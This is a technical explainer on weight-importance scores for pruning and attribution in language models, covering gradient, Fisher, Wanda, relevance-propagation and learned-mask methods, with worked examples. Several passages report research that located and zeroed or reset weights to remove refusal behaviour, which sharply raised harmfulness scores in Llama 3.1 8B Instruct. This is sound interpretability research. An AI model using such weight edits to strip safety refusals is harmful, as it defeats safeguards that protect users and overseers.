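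This is good evidence for $|wg|$ as a pruning score and weaker evidence for attribution. Pruning depends on ranking the least important weights correctly, and setting those to zero is often a small change. Attribution concerns the highest-ranked weights, where the changes are larger and a linear estimate is more likely to fail.

Researchers still use second-order scores to compress models. *S³* (2026), a framework for removing weights in structured blocks, sums $\frac{1}{2}hw^2$ over each block. *Causal Mechanism Reduction* (2026) uses the same kind of approximation to estimate the effect of removing an attention head, but takes the derivatives with respect to the head's output.

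### Fisher scores

A related family replaces $h$ with the Fisher information, the average squared gradient of the log-probability:

$$F = \mathbb{E}\left[\left(\frac{\partial \log p(r \mid \text{prompt})}{\partial w}\right)^2\right], \qquad \text{score} = \tfrac{1}{2} F w^2.$$

The average runs over prompts and over responses $r$ drawn from the model's own predictions. The score can't be negative and requires only first derivatives.

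Unlike the other scores, $\frac{1}{2}Fw^2$ approximates the KL divergence between the model's predictions before and after zeroing the weight. But Laurent and colleagues show that *Optimal Brain Damage*, with the usual approximation to $h$, also estimates this divergence more than it estimates the change in loss.

In the example, we can treat the output $y$ as the mean of a normal distribution with variance 1. Then $F = 1$, and the scores are 4.5 and 0.5 for any target. At $t = 1$, the scores correctly measure how far the predictions would move, but not how much worse the predictions would get.

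That suggests using a Fisher score for the comparison set, where the aim is to keep the model's predictions unchanged. It would also let the control examples in Stoehr and colleagues' contrastive objective influence the scores, because the KL divergence has zero gradient at the original weights but does have curvature there, which is the Fisher information.

A common shortcut is to use the responses in the dataset instead of sampling new ones. The result, called the empirical Fisher, is the average of $g^2$ over the examples. With a single example, the score becomes $\frac{1}{2}(wg)^2$, which ranks the weights in the same order as SNIP and is zero whenever SNIP is zero. The shortcut therefore loses the main advantage of a curvature score in cases like $t = 2$.

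### Removing several weights at once

Zeroing both weights in the example makes the output 0. At $t = 2$ this costs 2, although the separate costs of 4.5 and 0.5 add up to 5. The expansion for two weights has an extra term:

$$\text{joint effect} = \text{effect}_1 + \text{effect}_2 + h_{12}\, w_1 w_2 = 4.5 + 0.5 + (1)(3)(-1) = 2.$$

The mixed second derivative $h_{12}$ measures how the gradient for one weight changes when the other weight moves. Here the two weights push the output in opposite directions, so removing the second reverses some of the increase in loss from removing the first. At $t = 1$, zeroing either weight raises the loss by 1.5, but zeroing both leaves it unchanged, because an output of 0 is as far from the target as an output of 2. Such cancellation also occurs in real models.

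None of the scores in the first table includes the interaction term, so the sum of the scores of 50,000 selected weights can poorly predict the effect of removing them all. Computing every interaction is infeasible because there is one for each pair of weights. Le Cun and colleagues considered even the 6.5 million terms for their network of 2,600 parameters too many.

Hassibi and Stork used the full matrix of second derivatives, $H$, in a method called Optimal Brain Surgeon. It also lets the remaining weights adjust to make up for the one removed. The score for weight $j$ is

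$$\frac{w_j^2}{2\,[H^{-1}]_{jj}},$$

where $[H^{-1}]_{jj}$ is the weight's diagonal entry in the inverse of $H$. In the example, someone who zeroes $w_1$ can raise $w_2$ from −1 to 2, and the output is 2 again. With that adjustment, losing either weight costs nothing.

This is useful for making a model smaller, and *Thanos* (2025) builds on it to prune language models. *Effective pruning of task-trained recurrent neural networks using noisy fluctuations* (2026) describes a version that removes the lowest-scoring connections in a single pass and then adjusts the rest. The score is usually the wrong measure for attribution, because a low score can mean that the model could work without a weight once the others are adjusted, even if it relies on that weight now.

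The formula also fails in the example, because every entry of $H$ is 1 and such a matrix has no inverse. According to the survey *Sparsity in Deep Learning* (2021), the method's assumptions include an invertible $H$ and a curvature that stays constant while the weights move to zero. Because the curvature may change, the survey suggests removing weights gradually or recomputing $H$ along the way. *Greedy-Gnorm* (2026) similarly recomputes its gradient-based scores for attention heads after each removal, because the old scores become outdated. The drawback for attribution is that, from the second round on, the scores describe a model that is already damaged.

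### Integrating along a path

Instead of adding more terms at one point, one can follow the gradient all the way to zero. For a single weight this gives the exact effect:

$$L(0) - L(w) = -w \int_0^1 g(\alpha w)\, d\alpha.$$

Here $g(\alpha w)$ is the gradient when the weight is scaled to a fraction $\alpha$ of its original value. At $t = 1$, the gradient for $w_1$ falls from 1 at the weight's original value to −2 at zero. Its average is −0.5, and $-3 \times -0.5$ gives the correct value, 1.5.

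Averaging the gradient along the path is most valuable when the model is very confident. If the weight $u$ in the two-token classifier were 10 instead of 2, the model would give the right token a probability of 0.99995, and the loss would be almost flat around that point. The first-order estimate of the effect of ablating $u$ would be 0.0005, and the curvature term would raise it only to 0.003, but the true effect would be 0.69. Averaging the gradient at ten evenly spaced points gives 0.68. Text that a model has memorised perfectly could easily cause the same problem.

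However, this calculation needs a separate path for every weight. Integrated gradients, a 2017 method originally meant for attributing a prediction to parts of the input, avoids that by moving everything together. Applied to weights, it scales them all by the same $\alpha$ and gives weight $i$ the score

$$-w_i \int_0^1 g_i(\alpha \mathbf{w})\, d\alpha,$$

where $\mathbf{w}$ is the list of all the weights. These scores add up to the effect of zeroing all the weights at once. In the example with $t = 2$ they are 3 and −1, which sum to the joint cost of 2. With $t = 1$ they are both zero, although zeroing either weight alone raises the loss by 1.5.

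So even though the scores add up to the correct total, individual scores can be useless for predicting individual ablations. Arora and colleagues discuss a theorem showing that methods whose scores add up to the total, and which are linear in the model, can fail to beat random guessing about how a model responds to local changes.

Scaling all of a language model's weights towards zero can also mislead, because the model may produce nonsense when its weights are halved, and its gradients there may have little to do with how the intact model works. A path between two working models is safer. Arora and colleagues compare their own method with one that follows a path from a base model to its chat version and takes the gradient at random points along it, a variant known as Expected Gradients.

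They scored whole rows of weight matrices in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and reset the top 1% of parameters to their values in the base model. The model's harmfulness score rose from 2.6 to 59.5 out of 100, so the top 1% include parameters that matter for refusal. But accuracy on an instruction-following test dropped from 74.7% to 47.5%, which suggests that many of those parameters also contribute to other abilities.

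### Averaging over examples

Each of these scores has to be averaged over examples, and for first-order scores, taking absolute values before averaging makes a big difference. For instance, the two-weight model could have two examples with the same inputs, one with $t = 1$ and the other with $t = 3$.

| | $w_1$ | $w_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Signed score, $t = 1$ | 3 | −1 |
| Signed score, $t = 3$ | −3 | 1 |
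| Average signed score | 0 | 0 |
| Average absolute score | 3 | 1 |
| Average measured rise in loss | 4.5 | 0.5 |

The signed average is the correct first-order estimate of the change in average loss. Orgad and colleagues note that it equals the weight times the gradient of the average loss, so it doesn't require a separate gradient for each example. Here the signed average is zero for both weights, so both look irrelevant. The absolute average ranks them correctly, but it estimates how strongly a weight affects the loss on a typical example, in either direction, rather than the change in average loss.

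Molchanov, Tyree and colleagues (2016), in *Pruning Convolutional Neural Networks for Resource Efficient Inference*, explain why the absolute average works well on a trained network. As training finishes, the gradients from different examples cancel out, so the average signed score tends to zero, but the spread of the signed scores does not. If these scores follow a normal distribution around zero, the average absolute score is about 0.8 times their standard deviation. The same spread determines the empirical Fisher score, so absolute first-order scores can pick up some of the information that the curvature would supply. In the table, the average squared gradient is 1 for both weights, which gives Fisher scores of 4.5 and 0.5. These exactly match the measured rises.

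Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019), in *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, scored attention heads similarly and called the absolute value crucial, because examples with large positive and negative values would otherwise cancel out. They ranked heads by this score and could remove 20% of the heads from a translation model and 40% from the language model BERT without noticeable harm. *Entropy Meets Importance* (2025) uses an absolute head score for the same reason.

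However, an absolute score can't distinguish heads that help from heads that hurt. When Michel and colleagues removed heads one at a time from one part of the translation model, only 8 of the 96 removals made a statistically significant difference, and 4 of those 8 improved the translations.

Published descriptions of "SNIP" can also refer to different procedures. Lee and colleagues take the absolute value after averaging over a batch of examples, while Michel and colleagues take it for each example before averaging. In the table, the first procedure gives 0 and 0 and the second gives 3 and 1. Batches of eight give scores somewhere in between, so changing the batch size can change the ranking. Some cancellation is unavoidable even with the second procedure, because the gradient for a single response is a sum over its tokens.

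### Signed for the target, unsigned for the comparison set

Pruning research found that absolute values work better, whereas Orgad and colleagues found that the sign was essential. The results are compatible because the researchers had different goals. Pruning shrinks a model by removing weights that have little influence in either direction. Orgad and colleagues were looking for weights that push the model towards harmful answers, and zeroing weights that push the other way makes the model more harmful.

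Orgad and colleagues use absolute scores for the comparison set, which is closer to the pruning case, because positive and negative scores can cancel out. For example, a weight with a signed score of 5 on half of the ordinary tasks and −5 on the other half has a signed average of zero. A signed comparison would leave it unprotected, although removing it could seriously damage performance on half of the tasks. They add that the sign is more sensitive to noise and harder to interpret on such varied material. In their tests, using signed scores for the target and absolute scores for the comparison set gave the best balance between reducing harmful answers and preserving other abilities.

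Zeroing weights that their signed method scored on refusals failed to remove refusal properly, so they went back to the scores for harmful answers and zeroed the weights with the most positive values, which suppress such answers. This removed refusal with about 2,600 times fewer weights than the method of Wei and colleagues and did somewhat less damage to general abilities, even though positive scores are in principle less reliable.

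In Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, the weights found by the two methods overlapped by only 0.02%. How closely the two sets are related depends on how that percentage was calculated. Elsewhere, Orgad and colleagues divide the number of shared weights by the number in either set. If they used the same measure here, the difference in size alone would cap the overlap at about 0.04%, and 0.02% would mean that roughly half of the smaller set lies inside the larger one.

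## Scoring weights without a backward pass per behaviour

The gradient scores all need a backward pass. After the model runs on an example, this pass works back from the loss through every layer to compute the gradient for each weight. Weight times activation needs only the forward pass. Relevance propagation also needs a backward pass, but it uses different rules and passes back the model's output score instead of the gradient of a loss.

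### Weight times activation

Sun, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *A Simple and Effective Pruning Approach for Large Language Models*, introduced a pruning method called Wanda. For the weight $W_{ij}$, which connects input $j$ of a matrix to output $i$, the score is

$$S_{ij} = |W_{ij}| \cdot \|X_j\|_2.$$

$X_j$ lists the values of input $j$ at every token of the example texts, and $\|X_j\|_2$ is the square root of the sum of their squares. In models above about six billion parameters, a few activations are roughly 100 times larger than the rest. A small weight that multiplies one of these can matter more than a large weight elsewhere.

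Suppose a matrix has two inputs and two outputs, and a text has two tokens. Input 1 has the values 3 and 4 on those tokens, so its norm is 5. Input 2 has the values 0.6 and 0.8, so its norm is 1.

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 0.4 & 1.0 \\ 0.6 & -1.5 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad S = \begin{pmatrix} 2.0 & 1.0 \\ 3.0 & 1.5 \end{pmatrix}$$

The largest weight is $W_{22}$, but $W_{21}$ has the highest score. Zeroing $W_{21}$ changes the second output by 1.8 at one token and 2.4 at the other, and $\sqrt{1.8^2 + 2.4^2} = 3$. The score therefore measures exactly how much the matrix's own output would change. Sun and colleagues compare it to applying *Optimal Brain Damage* to each output separately, to preserve that output rather than the training loss.

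The score does not depend on anything after the matrix. Suppose the behaviour of interest is a logit difference $\Delta$. The rest of the model sets $\Delta$ to the first output, $y_1$, for behaviour A and to $-y_2$ for behaviour B.

| Weight | Wanda score | Average fall in $\Delta$ when zeroed, behaviour A | Average fall in $\Delta$ when zeroed, behaviour B |
|---|---|---|---|
| $W_{11} = 0.4$ | 2.0 | 1.4 | 0 |
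| $W_{12} = 1.0$ | 1.0 | 0.7 | 0 |
| $W_{21} = 0.6$ | 3.0 | 0 | −2.1 |
| $W_{22} = -1.5$ | 1.5 | 0 | 1.05 |

The top-scoring weight has no effect on behaviour A and works against behaviour B. The score measures how heavily the model uses a weight on some text, which can differ greatly from the weight's effect on a behaviour. A researcher can target the score at a behaviour only by choosing the text. For the prompt "The keys to the cabinet", each weight's score is the same whether the researcher is studying the prediction of "are" or "is".

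This also limits what a set difference can find. All the weights in a column share the same input, so switching from reading passages to maths problems multiplies all their scores by the same factor. Subtracting the reading list from the maths list therefore picks out inputs that are more active on maths, but keeps only the middling weights attached to them. Suppose an input has a norm of 5 on maths and 4 on reading, and a weight needs a score of 2 to make either list. Weights larger than 0.4 make the maths list, and those larger than 0.5 also make the reading list, so subtraction keeps the weights between 0.4 and 0.5 and discards the column's largest ones.

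None of this matters much for pruning. When Sun and colleagues used Wanda scores to remove half the weights of LLaMA-7B, its perplexity (the exponential of the average loss per token) rose from 5.68 to 7.26. Removing the smallest weights instead raised it to 17.29. A low Wanda score is good evidence that the model can do without a weight, because a weight that barely changes its matrix's output can barely change anything later. A high score doesn't support the conclusion that the model needs the weight.

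### The MathNeuro study

Christ, Gottesman and colleagues (2024), in *Math Neurosurgery*, used the Wanda score to look for weights specific to maths. Their method, MathNeuro, selects the weights that score in the top K% of their layer for maths problems but not for another task. The other task was either RACE, a reading comprehension test, or MMLU, a test of general knowledge.

They studied five models of 1 to 8 billion parameters: Phi 1.5, Gemma 2 2B, and the 1B, 3B and 8B versions of Llama 3. They compared MathNeuro with three baselines:

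- Wanda alone, which takes the top K% for maths and subtracts nothing.
- LAPE, which selects neurons by how often they are active on each task. Other researchers had designed it to find neurons specific to one language.
- Random weights, in the same number as MathNeuro had selected.

For each model, they tried eight values of K between 0.01% and 15% and reported the best. They repeated the scoring five times on new samples of 500 examples per task and measured maths accuracy on a fixed set of 200 GSM8K problems.

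Zeroing the MathNeuro weights wiped out maths performance in all five models, while accuracy on RACE and MMLU fell by about as much as it did after zeroing random weights. Zeroing the weights chosen by Wanda on its own destroyed the other abilities as well as the maths, and LAPE gave inconsistent results. In Llama 3.2 1B, the best K was 15%, and the weights left after subtraction made up 1.5% or 1.8% of the model's parameters, depending on the comparison task. This is more than a thousand times the share that Orgad and colleagues removed to suppress harmful answers.

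The random baseline is a weak control because the MathNeuro weights all come from the top of the maths ranking, while most random weights have low scores. A harder test would be to reverse the subtraction, reading minus maths, which would give a set of similarly large and active weights, and check whether removing them leaves maths performance intact.

Another concern is that GSM8K requires a long worked solution, while RACE and MMLU are multiple-choice, so damage to the ability to write several coherent steps could look like damage to maths ability. After pruning, Llama 3.2 1B answered a GSM8K question incoherently but still gave sensible answers on the other two tests. Christ and colleagues have some evidence against this explanation. Removing the weights found with GSM8K also destroyed performance on MathQA, which is multiple-choice, but mostly preserved the model's ability to predict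 Wikipedia text. A comparison task with long answers and no maths would test this explanation more directly.

### Scaling the maths weights up

Christ and colleagues also multiplied the selected weights by 1.1, or by 1.01 in the 8B model. GSM8K accuracy rose by 3 to 6 percentage points across the models, or 6 to 12 more correct answers out of 200, with no meaningful loss on the other tests. The relative gains were 4 to 17%. On MATH, a harder set of problems, smaller factors produced relative gains of 5 to 35%.

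Scaling up Wanda's weights tended to hurt or help only slightly, while scaling up random weights helped in some models but not others. The researchers chose the K and scaling factor that gave the best result, so the reported gains are probably somewhat too high. But every factor tried in the GSM8K search improved accuracy in every model.

In *LLM Parameters for Math Across Languages*, Shomali, Victor and colleagues (2026) repeated the procedure on three models in English, German, French and Hindi, and read the answers that scaling had corrected. The reasoning was largely unchanged, and most of the gains came from fixing arithmetic slips. In Qwen3 4B, zeroing a very small set of "maths" weights raised English GSM8K accuracy, mainly because the model formatted its answers better and followed the worked examples in the prompt more closely. The selected weights evidently affect more than mathematical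 reasoning.

Shomali and colleagues also removed random portions of the selected set. Accuracy fell roughly in proportion to the number of weights removed, and which weights they removed made little difference, so a few crucial weights can't account for the effect. Mishra likewise could not localise importance in reasoning models to groups smaller than about 100 neurons, because the effects of single neurons cancelled out.

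### Stability with little data

With only one maths problem and one example of the other task, MathNeuro still isolated maths better than the baselines did, although pruning damaged other abilities more than it did with 500 examples. The gains from scaling the weights were similar to those with 500 examples or somewhat smaller.

With 100 or more examples, two separate samples gave sets of weights that overlapped by about 95% or more. This figure is not directly comparable with the much lower overlap that Li and colleagues found for refusal weights, because they counted only weights shared by all ten of their lists. More importantly, little in a Wanda score can change between samples, because the factor $|W_{ij}|$ is fixed and all the weights in a column share one estimated norm. Ranking weights by size alone would give an overlap of 100% without using any maths problems. The high overlap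 shows that sampling noise is small, but not that the method has found the right weights.

### Why the maths weights look evenly spread

MathNeuro takes the top K% of weights within each layer, and the 16 layers of Llama 3.2 1B are the same size, so each layer supplies exactly one sixteenth of the maths list before the subtraction. This would be true even if every maths score in layer 10 were a hundred times larger. Christ and colleagues found roughly equal numbers of selected weights in each layer and took this as a sign that models distribute maths throughout their parameters, but the selection rule itself makes the layers' shares equal before the subtraction.

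Only the subtraction can create a difference between layers, so the even result means that the maths and reading lists overlap by a similar amount in each layer. Maths could still depend equally on all layers, or mostly on three of them. Ranking all the weights together wouldn't solve the problem, because a Wanda score measures a change in one matrix's output, and a change of the same size can matter much more in one layer than in another. Removing the selected weights from one layer at a time and measuring the loss of accuracy would be a better test.

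The same issue affects Shomali and colleagues' comparison of languages. They found the most maths-specific weights in English and the fewest in Hindi, in line with the models' accuracy, and suggested that the English maths circuit is more distributed and resilient. But the maths list has the same length in every language, so the higher count in English means only that the maths and comparison lists overlap less in that language. Their results on weights shared between languages are more informative, because the overlap between two languages' maths sets could vary by layer. This overlap peaked in the middle layers, where it was well above chance.

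### Relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation starts from an output of the model, usually the logit of the predicted token, and divides it among the parts that produced it. If a matrix computes $y_i = \sum_j W_{ij} x_j$ and output $i$ has relevance $R_i$, then the share that passes through weight $W_{ij}$ is

$$R_{ij} = \frac{W_{ij}\,x_j}{y_i}\,R_i.$$

The relevance of input $j$ is the sum of the shares it receives from all outputs, and the procedure then repeats for the previous layer. Total relevance stays the same at each step, a property called conservation. In practice, a tiny constant added to $y_i$ prevents division by zero.

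The method originally scored inputs, but *Attribution-guided Pruning for Compression, Circuit Discovery, and Targeted Correction in LLMs* (Vakilzadeh Hatefi, Dreyer and colleagues, 2025) uses $R_{ij}$ to score the weight itself. At the first token of the example, $y_1 = 0.4 \times 3 + 1.0 \times 0.6 = 1.8$. For behaviour A, all the relevance belongs to $y_1$, so $W_{11}$ receives 1.2, $W_{12}$ receives 0.6, and the second row receives nothing. Averaged over both tokens, the scores are 1.4, 0.7, 0 and 0, which exactly match the measured effects in the table. The scores for behaviour B also match exactly, including the negative sign for $W_{21}$.

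In a purely linear model like this one, multiplying each weight by the gradient of $\Delta$ would give the same numbers. The two methods differ only at the nonlinear steps, where relevance propagation treats some quantities as constants. *RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) lists the usual rules for transformers.

Normalisation shows why the rules can help. Suppose a model divides the vector (3, 4) by its length, 5, so the first entry of the output is 0.6. For that output, the products of activation and gradient are 0.384 and −0.384, which sum to zero because doubling the whole vector would leave the output unchanged. Holding the divisor at 5 instead gives shares of 0.6 and 0, which sum to the output. Zeroing the first entry lowers the output by 0.6, and zeroing the second raises it by 0.4, so the altered rule is exact for the first entry but misses the second entry's effect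 on the divisor. With thousands of entries, a typical one hardly changes the divisor, though one of the unusually large activations could.

### Dividing relevance in attention

An attention head multiplies the values it takes from each token by its attention pattern, which is how strongly it draws on each token. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues use a rule that holds the pattern constant, so all the relevance flows through the values. This would be a poor choice for scoring weights, because the query and key matrices affect the output only through the pattern, and all their weights would score zero.

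Vakilzadeh Hatefi and colleagues use AttnLRP, a version of layer-wise relevance propagation that also propagates relevance through the attention pattern. Liu, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Attribution-Guided Continual Learning for Large Language Models*, explain that its rule for products gives half the relevance to each factor. They extend the rule to every matrix, giving half the relevance to the weights and half to the inputs.

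Because of the halving, each type of matrix in an attention part receives a fixed share of the total relevance, whatever the text or behaviour. Under the formulas of Liu and colleagues, the output matrix receives half, the value matrices receive an eighth, and the query and key matrices receive a sixteenth each. The remaining quarter goes to the input. A chart of total relevance by matrix type would therefore show only the halving rule, although individual weights within a matrix can still differ. Vakilzadeh Hatefi and colleagues avoid the split between weights and inputs by giving each weight its full $R_{ij}$.

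### How well relevance scores perform

Vakilzadeh Hatefi and colleagues first removed half the weights in three models, having scored the weights using 128 text samples. The table gives the resulting perplexity (lower is better) on Wikipedia text.

| Model | Intact | Smallest weights removed | Wanda | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyLlama | 7.98 | 24.42 | 11.52 | 11.85 |
| Llama-2-7B | 5.48 | 16.13 | 6.94 | 7.14 |
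| Llama-3-8B | 6.13 | 206.82 | 9.86 | 9.82 |

Wanda was slightly better overall and gave higher average accuracy on standard tests in all three models. Relevance scores were less stable with few samples but improved steadily with more. With 8,192 samples, TinyLlama's perplexity fell to 11.35.

The order of the methods changed when they looked for the weights behind a particular task. They gave OPT-125M, a small open model, sentences like "Anna and Tom went to the park. Tom gave a ball to", which should continue with "Anna". They then removed MLP weights, starting with the lowest-scoring, and tracked accuracy. They could remove more weights before the task failed with relevance scores than with Wanda or a gradient score. They ranked weights in the way that suited each method best, which was within rows for Wanda and across layers for the other two.

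They also tried to correct unwanted behaviour by scoring each component as its relevance on ordinary text minus its relevance on toxic or repetitive text, then removing the lowest-scoring components. Removing 100 MLP neurons, about 0.3% of those considered, made the responses less toxic on average, in the best case without raising perplexity. Removing about 7,000 individual weights reduced repetition. The effect varied considerably between prompts, and the prompt-by-prompt results are for the same 93 toxic and 53 repetitive prompts used to compute the scores, so performance on new prompts could be worse.

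Results for activations also suggest that the altered rules can correct serious errors in gradients. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues measured the true effects of replacing activations in GPT-2 Large on a similar task with two names. For MLP block outputs, the correlation with the true effects was 0.006 for the standard gradient estimate and 0.956 for the relevance estimate. The experiment did not score weights, so the advantage may be smaller for them.

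### Protecting weights during further training

Liu and colleagues used relevance for continual learning, in which a model learns several tasks one after another and tends to forget the earlier ones. They first trained a separate copy of the model on each task and scored its weights on examples it answered correctly. During sequential training, they multiplied each weight's gradient by $1 - \bar{R}$, where $\bar{R}$ is the weight's highest normalised relevance on any earlier task. A weight with $\bar{R} = 0.9$ therefore receives a tenth of the usual gradient.

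| Model and tasks | Relevance method, average score | Best alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B, ten Concept-1K tasks | 16.35 | 13.75 |
| GPT-2, ten Concept-1K tasks | 7.92 | 7.57 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, seven TRACE tasks | 41.99 | 36.45 |

The improvement is clear for Llama and small for GPT-2. Liu and colleagues write that their method was best on nine of the ten GPT-2 tasks, but in their results table it is ahead on five and tied on one.

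One of the alternatives protected weights according to their Fisher information. It did badly in two of the three comparisons, and with it GPT-2 scored close to zero even on the task it had just been trained on. A poor ranking of the weights would not normally prevent a model from learning a new task, so the penalty may have been too strong. The other alternatives were plain sequential training, mixing in old examples and freezing the lower layers. None of the alternatives used the same gradient rule with a different score, so the experiment supports protecting individual weights but can't show that relevance is a better score than weight times gradient.

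### Choosing a score

Signed weight times gradient is the sensible default for finding the weights behind a specific behaviour, because it depends on the chosen loss as well as the text.

Wanda is the better choice for shrinking a model when data or memory is limited. It could also serve as a comparison score that takes little compute, since removing a weight that the model uses heavily on ordinary text is risky. As a target score, it is suitable only for a first look, and an ablation should follow before anyone describes the selected weights as specific to maths or anything else.

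Relevance propagation is worth trying when gradient scores fail to predict the results of ablations and plenty of examples are available. It can also start from a logit difference. Anyone who uses it for a component map should first work out which totals the propagation rules fix in advance.

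## Learning which weights matter, and locating what fine-tuning changed

Most gradient scores ignore interactions between weights. Mask learning accounts for them by training on the effect of switching off many parts of the model at once. The researcher freezes the model and attaches a number between 0 and 1 to each unit, which can be a weight, a row of a matrix or a head. The researcher then trains these numbers by gradient descent to preserve the behaviour with most units switched off, and keeps the units with high values.

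### Masks with a sparsity penalty

A unit with mask value $m$ contributes $m$ times its normal value plus $1-m$ times a replacement. The replacement can be zero, an activation from another prompt, or a weight from another version of the model. If preserving the behaviour were the only goal, training could leave every mask near 1, so older methods also charge for each open unit:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{task}} + \lambda \sum_i P(m_i \neq 0).$$

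The penalty uses a probability because a count of open units changes in jumps and has no useful gradient. *Learning Sparse Neural Networks through L0 Regularization* (2017) avoids this problem by drawing each mask value at random during training, from a distribution that often gives exactly 0 or exactly 1. Training adjusts each unit's odds of being open, and a threshold on those odds determines which units stay open at the end.

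*Multi-Granular Node Pruning for Causal Circuit Discovery* (Haider, Rizwan and colleagues, 2025) applied this recipe to GPT-2, with masks on whole blocks, heads and neurons at once. On a task of working out who received an object, the method removed half the MLP blocks and 76% of the attention heads, and the model still chose the right name 95.8% of the time. An earlier method, which masks the connections between components, removed 43% of the heads and no MLP blocks, and the model chose correctly 95.2% of the time. But the smaller circuit was less faithful to the original model's predictions, with a KL divergence of 0.47, compared with 0.17 for the earlier method.

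Learned masks can find much smaller circuits than gradient attribution. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) reports this result at every level of loss tested. The learned masks required 32 rounds of tuning, with eight pruning runs in each.

### Why these masks are hard to train

One problem is that the random model used in training differs from the finished one. With Haider and colleagues' settings, a unit with even trainable odds is exactly 0 in 17% of draws. Out of a hundred such units, about 17 would be 0 at any moment during training, which would lower the penalty accordingly, but the final threshold would keep all hundred.

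In hundreds of runs with the penalty on the image classifier ResNet-50, Gale, Elsen and Hooker (2019), in *The State of Sparsity in Deep Neural Networks*, got either full accuracy with nothing removed or a sparse network that did little better than guessing. The same penalty worked on a translation transformer. They were training the weights along with the masks, so the problem may well be milder with a frozen model.

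The other problem is that each run gives a mask for only one sparsity level. *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning* (2024) replaces the fixed penalty with one that pulls the mask towards a target sparsity. A researcher can still sort the resulting values and choose a different cutoff, but *Cache Me If You Can* (2025), which learns masks for attention heads, reports the best performance near the sparsity used in training. Comparing the top 0.1%, 1% and 10% therefore requires training several masks, and the smallest set may not lie inside the larger ones.

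### Matryoshka Attribution

The method of Arora and colleagues, Matryoshka Attribution, drops the penalty and learns one ranking for all sparsity levels. Every unit starts with a score of 0. Each training step then goes as follows:

1. Draw a budget $k$ at random, between 1 and one less than the number of units.
2. Turn the scores into mask values $\alpha_i = \sigma(s_i + c_k)$, where $\sigma(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$. The constant $c_k$ is the same for all units and makes the mask values add up to $k$.
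3. Run the model with each unit mixed according to its mask value, and compute the loss for the behaviour.
4. Update the scores by gradient descent.

The model's own weights never change. An example with three units shows one step with $k = 1$ and a learning rate of 1. The effect column gives made-up values for the rate at which the loss changes as a unit's mask value rises.

| Unit | Score | Mask at $k=1$ | Mask at $k=2$ | Effect on loss at $k=1$ | New score |
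|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 0.71 | 0.96 | −1 | 1.86 |
| B | 0 | 0.25 | 0.75 | −3 | 0.25 |
| C | −2 | 0.04 | 0.29 | +1 | −2.11 |

Unit A lowers the loss but its score still falls, because the units compete for a fixed budget and A helps less than average. The gradient for each score is

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial s_i} = \alpha_i(1-\alpha_i)(e_i - \bar{e}),$$

where $e_i$ is the unit's effect and $\bar{e}$ is the average effect, weighted by $\alpha(1-\alpha)$. That factor is largest for mask values near 0.5, so training concentrates on the units whose place in the budget is undecided.

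Raising $k$ raises every mask value but never changes their order, so the top 1% is always part of the top 2%. The method is named after nested dolls for this reason. The drawback is that the best small set may not lie inside the best larger one. For example, if a model adds up four weights, 3, −1, 2 and −2, and should output 2, the best single weight to keep is the 2, but the best pair is 3 and −1, so no ranking can give both.

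In practice this may matter little, at least for large components. Arora and colleagues trained two older kinds of mask separately at several sparsity levels and found that, on average, 97% of each smaller set reappeared in the larger ones for one kind and 90% for the other. Training a separate mask for each level took about 50 times as much compute as Matryoshka Attribution.

### The link to gradient scores

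A weight's effect $e_i$ is its gradient times the difference between its normal value and its replacement. If the replacement is zero, this is the signed score, weight times gradient. The first update therefore uses a familiar gradient score with the average subtracted, computed in a partly masked model.

At the start all scores are equal, so every unit has the same mask value, $t = k/N$ for $N$ units. Drawing $k$ at random then amounts to picking a random point on the straight line between the fully replaced model and the intact one. Arora and colleagues prove that, in expectation, one step of plain gradient descent gives integrated gradients with the average subtracted:

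$$\mathbb{E}[s_i] \approx -\frac{\eta}{6}\left(\text{IG}_i - \overline{\text{IG}}\right).$$

Here $\eta$ is the learning rate, and the integral weights each point on the line by $6t(1-t)$, which is largest in the middle. The approximation error shrinks as the number of units grows.

Later steps differ from integrated gradients because the mask values are no longer equal. The gradients then come from models in which the low-ranked units are mostly removed, which is closer to how the researcher will use the ranking. The scores no longer measure amounts of loss. Adding 5 to all of them would change nothing, because $c_k$ would fall by 5.

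The proof does not cover Adam, the optimiser most people would use. Adam divides each update by the recent size of the gradient, and with its default settings the first update keeps little more than the gradient's sign. As a result, on four arithmetic-like tasks, MLP neurons known to matter ranked no higher than chance. Raising a small constant in Adam's formula from $10^{-8}$ to $10^{-2}$ preserved the size of the effects and fixed the problem.

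### What the extra training buys

Arora and colleagues first tested the method on activations, using the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark. The test keeps the top-ranked components, replaces the activations of the rest with values from another prompt, and measures the logit difference as a share of the intact model's. The results are averaged over sets of different sizes. Matryoshka Attribution scored 2.06 for heads and MLP blocks, against 1.31 for Expected Gradients. Its rankings differed from those of weaker gradient methods mainly on MLP blocks. With learning switched off, the method scored 1.33, so nearly all of the gain comes from updating the components' scores.

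Sets of components that matched the intact model at every size would score about 1, so a higher score is not necessarily better. A score of 2.06 means that the selected components typically exaggerate the behaviour, because the ranking leaves out components that work against it. The amount of exaggeration depends on the training loss. On another group of ten tasks, training on the logit difference gave 1.67, while training to match the model's full predictions with KL divergence gave 0.98. Both versions did equally well on a measure that rewards getting the right answer with few components. The KL loss is better for learning how the model normally works.

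Toy models, unlike real ones, can be built so that we know which units matter. In *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) trained a network to imitate known connections between 128 inputs and 128 outputs through only 16 dimensions. Multiplying the network's two matrices gives one effective, or "virtual", weight for each of the 16,384 input-output pairs. Only about 200 pairs have a real connection. Many other virtual weights, called interference weights, are non-zero only because the features share dimensions.

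Arora and colleagues rebuilt the toy model, keeping its first matrix fixed, and ranked the virtual weights. Expected Gradients was best at recovering the real connections. It and Matryoshka Attribution nearly matched the ranking from ablating each weight separately, and both were far better than ranking by weight size or the other easily computed rules that Olah and colleagues had tried. Matryoshka Attribution's learned ranking did better only when many weights were removed at once. Its best sets of weights even had a lower loss than the intact network, because they excluded harmful interference. So a gradient method may be enough for finding important weights one by one, while learning the ranking helps when the aim is to find a set that works together.

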